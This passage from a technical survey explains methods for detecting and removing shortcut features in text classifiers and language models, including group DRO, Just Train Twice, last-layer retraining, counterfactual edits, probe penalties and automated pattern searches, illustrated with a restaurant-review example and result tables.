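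The sum gives the exact contribution of the concept's activation, but it doesn't measure the effect of the concept in the text. The "food" activation might respond to praise as well as to food, or fail to respond to a dish that the model has rarely encountered. To measure the effect of food in a review, a developer would still have to edit the mentions of food and compare the outputs. If the library has no entry for a concept that the model relies on, that concept's contribution may end up unlabeled in the remainder.

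## Removing a shortcut once it is known

Suppose the developer has added and removed mentions of food in reviews and found that the classifier relies on those mentions. Older methods for removing the shortcut change how much each review counts in training, the loss function, or which reviews are in the dataset. Newer methods limit how far fine-tuning can change the model's representations, or correct the model's predictions without changing the model.

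### Giving the exceptions more weight

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so mistakes on the 100 exceptions to the food rule cost little. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) instead minimizes the loss on whichever group the model handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues write this as

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $g$ is a group of $n_g$ examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut feature. The food rule gets two of the four groups entirely wrong, so it does very badly by this measure.

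The program keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. After each example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then scales the model's update by the group's weight, so groups with high losses gain influence.

With BERT on MultiNLI, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 78%, while average accuracy fell by about a point. This worked only when training stopped early. Without early stopping, worst-group accuracy stayed at 66%, because BERT can fit its training examples almost perfectly, which leaves little loss to reduce in any group. Giving small groups a larger fixed weight resulted in 65% worst-group accuracy, apparently because it overemphasized the rarest group at the expense of the others.

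Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and when the groups are defined by a concept, some of those labels will be wrong. Suppose a labeler correctly labels 90% of the reviews that mention food and 90% of those that don't, and the developer reweights the reviews so that the four labeled groups count equally.

| True group | Reviews | Total weight after balancing |
|---|---|---|
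| Food, positive | 450 | 610 |
| Food, negative | 50 | 210 |
| No food, positive | 50 | 210 |
| No food, negative | 450 | 610 |

The odds that a review mentioning food is positive fall from 9:1 to about 3:1 rather than to 1:1, so part of the shortcut survives. However, Sagawa and colleagues found signs that group DRO still works when the groups are imperfect.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid labeling the training data by using a model's own mistakes. They train a first model for a short time and collect the set $E$ of training examples that it gets wrong. They then train a second model with the loss

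$$J = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

so each mistake counts $\lambda$ times. This uses the order of learning described earlier, in which models often learn the shortcut first.

In the restaurant example, suppose the first model has learned exactly the food rule. Then $E$ consists of the 100 exceptions. The table shows how well the food rule scores on the reweighted data.

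| $\lambda$ | Total weight of the exceptions | Food rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90% |
| 5 | 500 | 64% |
| 9 | 900 | 50% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 31% |

The opinion classifier scores 90% in every row because it gets a tenth of each group wrong. At $\lambda = 9$, a mention of food no longer helps. At $\lambda = 20$, the data contains a new shortcut in the opposite direction, since a mention of food suggests a complaint.

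Liu and colleagues used a smaller validation set with group labels to choose $\lambda$ and the length of the first stage. The method depended on these labels. On photos of land birds and water birds, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy and 62.5% when they chose them by average accuracy, compared with 72.6% for standard training.

On MultiNLI, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.6%, about half the gain from group DRO, but lowered average accuracy from 82.4% to 78.6%. The first model's mistakes did not identify the exceptions well. They included 67% of the worst group, which made up 1% of the data, but only 2.2% of the mistakes came from that group. These figures imply that the method gave extra weight to roughly 30% of the training set.

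The first model can also make too few mistakes for Just Train Twice to help. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on film review sentences in which capitalization matched the label 99% of the time. The first model got only 7 of 10,000 training examples wrong, and Just Train Twice did slightly worse than ordinary training.

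The procedure doesn't depend on words, so it should work for a concept if the first model fails on the exceptions. The developer would have to label the concept only in the validation set, which may be small enough to do by hand. The closest test used online comments, where those mentioning groups such as Muslims or women were more often labelled "toxic". Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.4% to 69.3%. But Liu and colleagues note that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments worked about as well as group DRO on this dataset, so we may learn little about the shortcut from the gain. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) also lists class balancing among the simple methods that can help.

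### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier that relies on food may still represent the customer's opinion internally and give it too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) builds on this idea with *deep feature reweighting*. The developer first trains the whole model in the ordinary way. They then freeze everything except the last layer, which turns the features $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_d)$ into a prediction, and train a new last layer on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. As *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains, this second step is a logistic regression, so with two labels it fits

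$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

In the restaurant data, the developer could take 50 reviews from each group. Food does not predict the label in those 200 reviews, so the regression should give it little weight.

Retraining the last layer requires group labels only for a small dataset, so labeling a concept by hand is realistic. But it can't restore a feature that the model has lost. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They trained the new classifier on selected features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Gradient starvation may also limit retraining, because a model that found the shortcut early may never have learned the intended feature well.

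### Training beside a model that knows only the shortcut

A *product of experts* changes the loss. The developer first trains a model that can use only the shortcut, for example one that sees whether a review mentions food and nothing else. They freeze it and train the main model on the combined prediction. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) gives the formula, in which the two models' scores for each label $j$ add up:

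$$e_j = w_j + m_j$$

Here $w_j$ comes from the shortcut model and $m_j$ from the main model. Adding the scores is the same as multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling. After training, the developer discards the shortcut model and uses the main model.

In the restaurant data, the shortcut model gives every review that mentions food a 90% chance of being positive. Suppose the main model starts by giving every review a 50% chance. The combined prediction is then off by 0.1 on each of the 450 positive food reviews and by 0.9 on each of the 50 negative ones. With logistic loss, each review pushes the main model toward the correct label in proportion to this error. The pushes total $450 \times 0.1 = 45$ toward positive and $50 \times 0.9 = 45$ toward negative. They cancel, so training does not push the main model to treat food as a good sign.

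This also fits the formula that Matton and colleagues derived for a classifier with a shortcut, $\operatorname{logit} f^*(x) + \lambda(s)$. The shortcut model supplies $\lambda(s)$, so the main model is left to learn $f^*$, the part based on opinion.

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) describes a variant that learns how much weight to give the shortcut model on each example. Training could set this weight to zero, which would let the main model learn the shortcut. To prevent this, the variant adds a penalty when the shortcut model's contribution comes too close to being equal for all labels.

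When the shortcut is a concept, it is hard to build a shortcut model that learns only that concept. If the developer trains the shortcut model on a list of food words that includes "delicious", it will also learn some genuine praise, and the main model will get less training signal to learn it. A yes/no label for food avoids this but brings back the labeling errors.

*Learning from others' mistakes* does not require the shortcut to be identified. It uses a deliberately weak model and assumes that this model will pick up the shortcuts. However, *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* points out that it is hard to choose a suitably weak model without knowing what the shortcut is.

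### Counterfactual texts written by people

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) changes the data instead, by having people edit texts just enough to reverse the label. In a restaurant review, an editor might change "my lamb arrived cold" to "my lamb arrived perfectly cooked". Both versions mention food, so food no longer predicts the label in these pairs, even if nobody suspected that shortcut.

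For NLI, editors changed either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs. The table shows a model's accuracy on ordinary and edited test pairs.

| Training data | Original pairs | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original pairs | 72.2% | 49.6% |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 original and edited pairs | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 64.3% |

On edited pairs, training on the mixed dataset worked better than training on 60 times as much ordinary data. But people edited the training and test pairs in the same way, so the model may partly have learned the editors' habits.

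The edits also made it harder to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. When editors changed only the premise, the same hypothesis appeared with two different labels. A hypothesis-only model scored 69% on SNLI after ordinary training and 44% after training on the mixed data, although the small size of the mixed dataset may explain part of the drop.

Results on other data are less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited pairs helped no more than adding a similar number of unedited ones, and could make models less robust on difficult examples.

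Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation for why training on edited examples can fail. Suppose the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is true, and an editor makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word appears with both labels, so a word-counting model trained on this pair learns to use only the verb. It will then miss the error if someone changes "two" to "three". A genuine feature that editors leave unchanged seems as irrelevant as a spurious one. Joshi and He prove that, for a linear model, if the edited features carry too little of the genuine signal, training with the edits gives a larger error than training without them.

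They tested this by sorting the SNLI edits by type and fine-tuning RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time.

| Type of edit in the test | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on insertions | Trained on phrase replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 74.9% | 79.3% | 76.4% |
| Word replacement | 75.2% | 67.8% | 77.1% |
| Number or quantity | 74.4% | 66.3% | 71.3% |
| Negation | 69.3% | 55.0% | 66.8% |
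| Deletion | 65.8% | 69.8% | 70.2% |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions and deletions but lowered it on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements, a broader category, did little harm to accuracy on other types of edit. On BoolQ, training on word replacements improved accuracy on every other type of edit, though the gain on negation was small enough to be chance. Edits can therefore help with features the editors didn't change, but narrow edits can also teach a model to ignore things that matter. On MultiNLI, a greater variety of edits improved accuracy when the size of the training set was fixed.

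Joshi and He also found that the edited NLI data strengthened the links between word overlap and entailment and between negation and contradiction. People who edit quickly rely on a few methods, just as SNLI's original writers did.

Language models can produce more varied edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites that change more of a text, and in some settings these improved sentiment classifiers more than human edits did. Edits can also target a known concept by adding it to texts while keeping the label, as in the GPT-3.5 rewrites that nearly halved DistilBERT's average Bias@C.

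### How much balance is enough

All these methods try to make the shortcut uninformative, but Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that they can't fully succeed. In their four-text example, balancing single words left predictive word pairs, and the same problem recurs with longer combinations. If a developer balances every combination up to the length of the longest text, each whole text must appear equally often with every label, so a model can't learn anything about the labels from the texts. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a point in between where the data has no spurious correlations but still has enough signal, and whether an algorithm could find it.

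Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that perfect balance would be undesirable. People leave much of what they mean unsaid, so readers rely on default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. These assumptions sometimes fail, but a model that never learned them would understand language worse. They would rather give models richer context, let them abstain or ask when the context is unclear, and replace large-scale fine-tuning with prompts that contain few or no examples.

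The impossibility argument is sound, but it concerns removing every spurious correlation, and a developer with a known shortcut needs to remove only one. In the restaurant example, giving the exceptions nine times the weight makes food uninformative and leaves the opinion classifier at 90%. Schwartz and Stanovsky concede in a footnote that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalization. The balance may not need to be exact, since the August 2026 study of feature strength found that the number of exceptions mattered more than their share.

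The argument about default assumptions applies only to some correlations. Gifts make people happy in the real world, but "cat" suggests contradiction in SNLI only because of how workers wrote the sentences. A developer can balance the data to remove the "cat" correlation and still keep the one about gifts. Food in restaurant reviews is a harder case. If customers in one town write about food mostly when they are pleased, guessing "positive" from "We had the ramen" is a reasonable default there but a mistake in a town with different habits. Whether to remove the correlation therefore depends on where the developer will use the model.

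Prompting, their alternative to fine-tuning, hasn't removed the problem either, since models also pick up shortcuts from prompts and from pretraining.

### Keeping words close to their old neighbors

The comparison of neighbors in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* also led to a fix for the shortcut. The researchers selected Amazon reviews so that all those containing "book" were positive and all those containing "movie" were negative. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbors of "movie" in RoBERTa's representations included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed", and "book" had moved close to "perfect" and "remarkable".

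To measure this shift, the researchers give a word a *spurious score*:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left| f^*(N_i^{\text{before}}) - f^*(N_i^{\text{after}}) \right|$$

$N_i$ is the word's $i$-th nearest neighbor before or after fine-tuning, $K$ is 100, and $f^*$ is the probability of a positive label according to a reference model trained on unbiased data. "Movie" scored 67.4 after biased training and 0.09 after unbiased training. "Film", which had no planted link, scored 0.03 after both.

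The repair limits how far fine-tuning can move the model from its starting point. One version penalizes changes in each token's representation, and another penalizes changes in the weights by adding $\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$ to the loss, where $\theta_0$ is the original weights. Two others freeze the language model. One of these trains only a classifier on top, and the other also trains prompt vectors. The table gives accuracy on test reviews with the planted link and on unbiased reviews that contain "book" or "movie".

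| Training | Link intact | Link broken |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Frozen model, new classifier | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Penalty on representations | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Penalty on weights | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Frozen model, trained prompt vectors | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased data | 94.8% | 95.6% |

Deep feature reweighting did worse than the two best versions here even though it had a full unbiased dataset for retraining the last layer. This supports the view that ordinary fine-tuning can damage the features themselves.

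The penalties don't require a named shortcut or group labels, but a developer has to choose their strength. Accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide to that choice, because a stronger penalty hardly lowered it while greatly improving accuracy on data where the link between the shortcut and the label was broken.

The researchers tested only single words. The penalties might also stop "ramen" and "lamb" from drifting toward praise together. But pretrained models already represent words for the same concept similarly, and a classifier on top can use that similarity even if the representations don't change. The frozen model's accuracy still fell by 12 points when the link broke, so keeping the representations fixed isn't enough. The researchers also acknowledge that the method can't correct associations from pretraining.

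### Correcting predictions instead of the model

The methods above require training, as does fine-tuning with a prompt that names the intended feature. Many developers use a model they can't retrain. Matton and colleagues' *counterfactual test-time augmentation* needs only its predictions. A second language model rewrites each text once for every value $s$ of the shortcut, and the corrected prediction is a weighted average:

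$$f_w(x) = \sum_s w_s(x)\, M(\tau(x,s))$$

$\tau(x,s)$ is the rewritten text and $M$ is the original model's probability. The lukewarm review had a 30% chance of being positive based on its opinion alone, but the classifier gave it 79% with a mention of food and less than 5% without one. Equal weights give both versions 42%, which is too high but no longer depends on the mention of food. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any fixed weights produce the same ranking of texts as the best predictor that ignores the shortcut.

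To get the probability right as well, each weight should be the chance that a training review with this opinion would have that shortcut value. Here the chance of mentioning food is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$, and the corrected prediction is

$$0.34 \times \frac{27}{34} + 0.66 \times \frac{3}{66} = 0.30$$

A developer without the training data can't calculate this chance directly. Matton and colleagues estimate it from the probability the model assigns to each rewritten text. This works only if those probabilities match the training data and the rewrites are otherwise equally natural. Their final method runs three checks on unlabeled texts and uses equal weights if any check fails.

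The researchers tested six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on their two tasks, grading mathematics solutions and telling attorneys from paralegals. One shortcut value appeared in 95% of the fine-tuning examples of one class and 5% of those of the other. They reversed this link in the test data. The table gives the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

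| Training and task | Uncorrected | Corrected | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the whole text, mathematics | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Fine-tuned on the whole text, occupation | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Fine-tuned on the label only, mathematics | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Fine-tuned on the label only, occupation | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Not fine-tuned, mathematics | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
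| Not fine-tuned, occupation | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

On occupations, the correction worked nearly as well as balanced training. On mathematics, it removed the influence of the user's stated opinion but did not make the models good at grading. In the first row, accuracy rose from 6% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The correction also lowers the score when the shortcut still holds. On test data with the same link as in training, the score for the models fine-tuned on the whole text fell from 0.961 to 0.725 on mathematics and from 0.988 to 0.921 on occupation.

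The developer must know the shortcut and all its values, but needs no labels. The method can handle concepts as well as single words. Gender, for example, appears in names, pronouns and other words, and Claude Opus rewrote all of them. Food would be harder to remove, because the editor must keep the opinion, and in "my lamb arrived cold" the opinion is about the food.

### Separating the shortcut from the task

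Singh's method uses probes to decide whether a shortcut needs removing, and then to remove it. During fine-tuning, one probe learns to recover the task label from the model's activations and another learns to recover the shortcut. If $w_c$ and $w_s$ are the two probes' weights, their alignment is

$$\left| \frac{w_c \cdot w_s}{\lVert w_c \rVert\, \lVert w_s \rVert} \right|$$

Singh proposes that a shortcut does harm when its direction aligns with the task's direction. An alignment of 0 means the two directions are unrelated, and 1 means they are the same. Singh's training adds a penalty that discourages this alignment, whereas LEACE erases a concept from the activations.

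Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on data in which 99% of examples followed a shortcut. The table shows the models' accuracy on test data where the shortcut was absent or unrelated to the label.

| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capital letters | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% |
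| "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% |
| Word overlap in MultiNLI | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Word overlap in MultiNLI | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% |

All four gains, across two models and two tasks, are exactly 10.0 points. Such a coincidence is unlikely, so the gains need independent replication before a developer relies on them.

The results also cast doubt on alignment as a warning sign, because a developer who trusted it would have left the speaker-label shortcut in place. Alignment for the speaker labels was close to zero in both models, which Singh interprets as a sign that the shortcut does little harm. But Llama's accuracy was 14.0 points lower without the labels than with them, almost the same as its 15.0-point gap for word overlap.

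The probes need a small balanced set of examples, 100 to 500 in Singh's measurements, labeled for both the task and the shortcut. A developer could label such a set for a concept like food, but Singh tested only features of form.

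## Finding shortcuts that nobody has named

Most of the tests and repairs described so far require someone to name a suspected shortcut first. Just Train Twice and the methods that use a deliberately weak model don't, but they also don't identify the shortcut, so nobody can check whether training removed the right thing.

Recent work often has the same limitation. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects *reward models*, which learn from people's choices how to score a language model's answers. It covers five biases chosen in advance, including length, bold text and exclamation marks, and leaves open whether the method would work for other biases.

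Researchers have begun to automate the search for possible shortcuts. Some ask a language model to read examples and propose candidates, and others extract candidates from a language model's activations.

### Patterns written as code

Ravuru and Srivastava used the automatic search in their UNMASK system to find the ten MultiNLI patterns they tested on BERT and RoBERTa. They gave GPT-4o 5,000 training pairs without the labels, in batches of 40, and asked for up to five surface patterns per batch. GPT-4o had to write each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. One line returns true if the premise and hypothesis share more than two words.

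Code can run such a test on every text and always gives the same answer for the same text. Language models are less reliable. When Ravuru and Srivastava asked Qwen3-32B, an open model, to detect ten simple patterns, its answers matched the code's 94% of the time overall, but only 85% when a pattern combined several conditions or involved negation.

The search produced 625 candidates, and 172 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and faulty code. On 70% of the data, they used Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely each link between a pattern and a label would be by chance, and corrected for the number of tests. They repeated the test on the other 30%. To pass, a pattern needed a significant link and an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. The researchers chose ten of the patterns that passed by combining the odds ratio with how common the pattern was and how often it indicated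 the right label.

### Checking whether the classifier uses them

Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether the classifier relied on a pattern by having GPT-4o edit texts to remove it while keeping the correct label. The code checked that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B labeled the edited pair without seeing the original label. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. The researchers counted a pattern as confirmed if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

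| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Fall for BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
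| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 8.6 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | BERT |
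| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

A pattern's odds ratio poorly predicted how much the models relied on it. The three word-overlap patterns had fairly low odds ratios but some of the largest effects, and the pattern with the highest odds ratio was the only one not confirmed in either model.

However, that last result may only reflect a lack of data. The 7.4-point fall was larger than the falls for two of the patterns that passed, but it came from just 27 texts, too few for a reliable test. There is stronger evidence that RoBERTa doesn't rely on its three other unconfirmed patterns, because their effects were below 3 points in all three training runs.

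Most of the nine confirmed patterns are versions of word overlap or negation, so they are not nine separate shortcuts. One edit often removes several patterns at once, and its whole effect is then counted for each of them. In one example, the hypothesis used the words "neither" and "no one" to deny that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. GPT-4o changed these to "cannot" and "unknown", which removed all four patterns at once.

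That edit also shows that a list of words doesn't fully capture the concept of negation. The code for negation checks for 21 words, which don't include "cannot" or "nobody". It therefore classified the edited hypothesis as free of negation, although the hypothesis still denies the same thing. If BERT relies on negation in general, edits like this will understate its reliance.

Otherwise, the edits were mostly sound. A human reviewer checked 100 of them, half from MultiNLI and half from a dataset of online comments, and found that 94 kept the right label and 98 removed the pattern. Running the language models for a full search and set of edits on MultiNLI cost about $10. But word overlap and negation have been well-known shortcuts in MultiNLI since 2019, and GPT-4o's training data probably described them, so finding them again is weaker evidence that the method can find unknown shortcuts.

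### Film reviews, where nothing was confirmed

The search found ten word patterns in each of two film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, with average odds ratios of about 5. The patterns were lists of words such as "superb" and "excellent", or "stupid" and "terrible". Five patterns from SST-2 and eight from IMDB occurred often enough to test on BERT, and none passed the test. Removing them lowered the probability of the associated label by an average of only 0.3 points for SST-2 and 0.7 for IMDB.

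Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because sentiment words express the label. An editor who removes "excellent" but has to keep the review positive will leave or add other praise, so a classifier that recognizes praise will give much the same answer. The result shows that BERT didn't depend on those particular words, but it may still have used them.

It also shows why the check is useful. A developer who relied on the statistics alone would have tried to remove these patterns. When the researchers did so for IMDB by retraining BERT's last layer, its accuracy fell slightly, from 92.1% to 91.9% on IMDB and from 91.4% to 90.7% on Yelp reviews.

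### Identity groups in online comments

Liu and colleagues tested Just Train Twice on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic online comments. People marked which comments mention any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white.

Word statistics alone would not have pointed to these identities as possible shortcuts, because the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults. UNMASK's ten patterns included terms for six of the eight identities, all except male and female, although the search never used the identity labels. UNMASK also found patterns that those labels don't cover, such as frequent use of "you".

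Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to define groups for deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on balanced groups. The table compares ways of choosing the groups for BERT. Worst-group accuracy here is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, one for each combination of identity and label.

| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
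| No retraining | 58.97% | 92.59% |
| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.80% | 90.44% |
| High-PMI words after UNMASK's statistical filter | 68.19% | 90.51% |
| Language model's patterns without the filter | 65.10% | 89.71% |
| UNMASK | 71.84% | 90.99% |

Earlier research had reached 70.1% with human-provided identity labels, so the automatically found patterns worked about as well. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.66% to 72.12%.

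Some of this gain may not come from finding the identities. Retraining with the insult words, which recovered none of the identities, still raised BERT's average score by 6 points, though the results varied widely between runs. Balancing the groups also balances toxic and non-toxic comments, and Liu and colleagues had found that this helps by itself. The comparison doesn't include a model retrained with only that balance.

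With a product of experts, worst-group accuracy was higher when the shortcut model used the high-PMI words (69.34%) than when it used UNMASK's patterns (65.96%). For all eight identities, UNMASK's version was more accurate on non-toxic comments and less accurate on toxic ones. It probably weakened the link between identity and toxicity more, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed more toxic comments. Average accuracy across the 16 groups differed by less than half a point.

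The best repair was different again on MultiNLI. Retraining the last layer lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62% to 38%, whereas a weighted product of experts raised its accuracy on HANS from 52% to 65%. Developers therefore can't tell which repair to use just by identifying a shortcut.

The test also cannot show whether a pattern is spurious. The largest effect in CivilComments came from words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so a developer might well want the classifier to use them.

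### Patterns in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models that records which answers to a prompt are better. It has six parts, and the patterns differed between them:

- In the part about staying on topic, answers of more than 300 words were more often the rejected ones, with an odds ratio of 6.4.
- In the safety part, a refusal phrase in response to a request for personal information had an odds ratio of 161 for the chosen answer.
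- In the mathematics part, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7 for the chosen answer.
- In the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

The researchers didn't test any reward model here, so these are only correlations in the data. Some may be part of the task, since refusing to reveal personal information is often the right response. Others are accidents of the prompts. For example, in one part of the data, responses that named a Harry Potter house tended to be the better ones.

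### Meanings that don't fit in a line of code

Ravuru and Srivastava state that UNMASK's search misses shortcuts based on topic, style and other aspects of meaning, because these can't be written as true-or-false tests on the text.

A list of words can partly stand in for a concept, as the religious terms did in CivilComments. For the restaurant reviews, GPT-4o could write a test that looks for "ramen", "pizza" and a dozen other dishes, but like any word list, it would have gaps. These gaps would also affect the edits. If GPT-4o replaced "ramen" with a dish that isn't on the list, the code would count the pattern as removed, even though the review would still be about food. The instructions forbid such replacements, but the code can't detect them.

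Some newer methods have a language model describe possible shortcuts in ordinary words instead. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a language model proposes concepts that might affect a decision, and a program changes each concept in the inputs and tests whether the decisions change. Across three decision tasks and seven models, the method found effects of gender and race in hiring, which researchers had already found by hand. It also found new effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing. Formality is a style, so UNMASK would probably have missed it.

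The method looks only for influences that are missing from a model's written reasoning, so it would not find a shortcut that appears there. Some of the effects it finds may also be legitimate, since certain jobs require good English.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a similar approach for reward models. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six traits that might raise a score without improving the answer, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. To reduce this bias, GPT-4o added such a trait to rejected answers while preserving their substance, and the reward model trained on the edited answers.

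These methods can test a concept only if a language model proposes it. They may never test a shortcut that is unusual or appears in few of the examples.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Xie and Al-Moubayed used to break GPT-2's activations into features, can produce a list of concepts without anyone proposing them. For an activation $x$, it computes

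$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $a$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ typically sets negative values to zero. One common version of training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstructions and the second penalizes activity, so the network uses few features for each text. *Position* (2025) explains the idea behind this, which is that a whole dataset may involve a huge number of concepts, but a single sentence involves only a few.

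A small example shows how the penalty works and can go wrong. Suppose "the ramen was wonderful" has the activation $(3, 4)$, and the autoencoder has three features. "Food" points in the direction $(1, 0)$, "praise" in the direction $(0, 1)$ and "praise for food" in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The autoencoder can reconstruct the activation exactly with 3 units of "food" and 4 of "praise", for a total of 7, or with 5 units of "praise for food". The penalty favors the smaller total, so "food" stays at zero even though the sentence is about ramen. Researchers call this problem *feature absorption*. A developer who counted how often the "food" feature was active would miss this review.

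### Searching a dataset for linked concepts

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used such features to search datasets for unexpected correlations. They ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded each feature's highest value on any token. A language model named the features by comparing ten phrases that activated each one with ten that didn't. Of the autoencoder's 65,536 features, 61,521 had names.

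To find linked concepts, they used a version of PMI that has a maximum of 1:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{1}{-\log p(i,j)}\,\log \frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active and $p(i,j)$ is the share in which both are. The value is 0 if the features are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. In the restaurant data, half the reviews mention food, half are positive and 45% are both. If one feature tracked food perfectly and another tracked praise, their NPMI would be $\log 1.8 / (-\log 0.45) = 0.74$.

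Many features occur together for obvious reasons, like "dog" and "pet". Jiang and colleagues therefore kept only pairs whose names had different meanings. In real datasets, they looked at pairs with an NPMI above 0.6. Filtering by name could also hide a shortcut between features whose names have similar meanings, such as "politeness" and "praise".

The researchers first tested the autoencoder method on links they had planted. They added ten texts to 990 from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. Some of the added texts were in Croatian with many emojis, some explained baseball in slang, and others expressed conservative economic views in an academic tone. The method recovered these links.

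For comparison, they asked a language model to read the texts and list up to ten correlations between features. It found the planted links only some of the time, and its answers changed when they shuffled the texts. In a larger test with 10,000 texts, the model read ten batches of 1,000. The table shows the number of batches in which it found each link.

| Planted link | Planted in 0.2% of texts | 0.5% | 1% |
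|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

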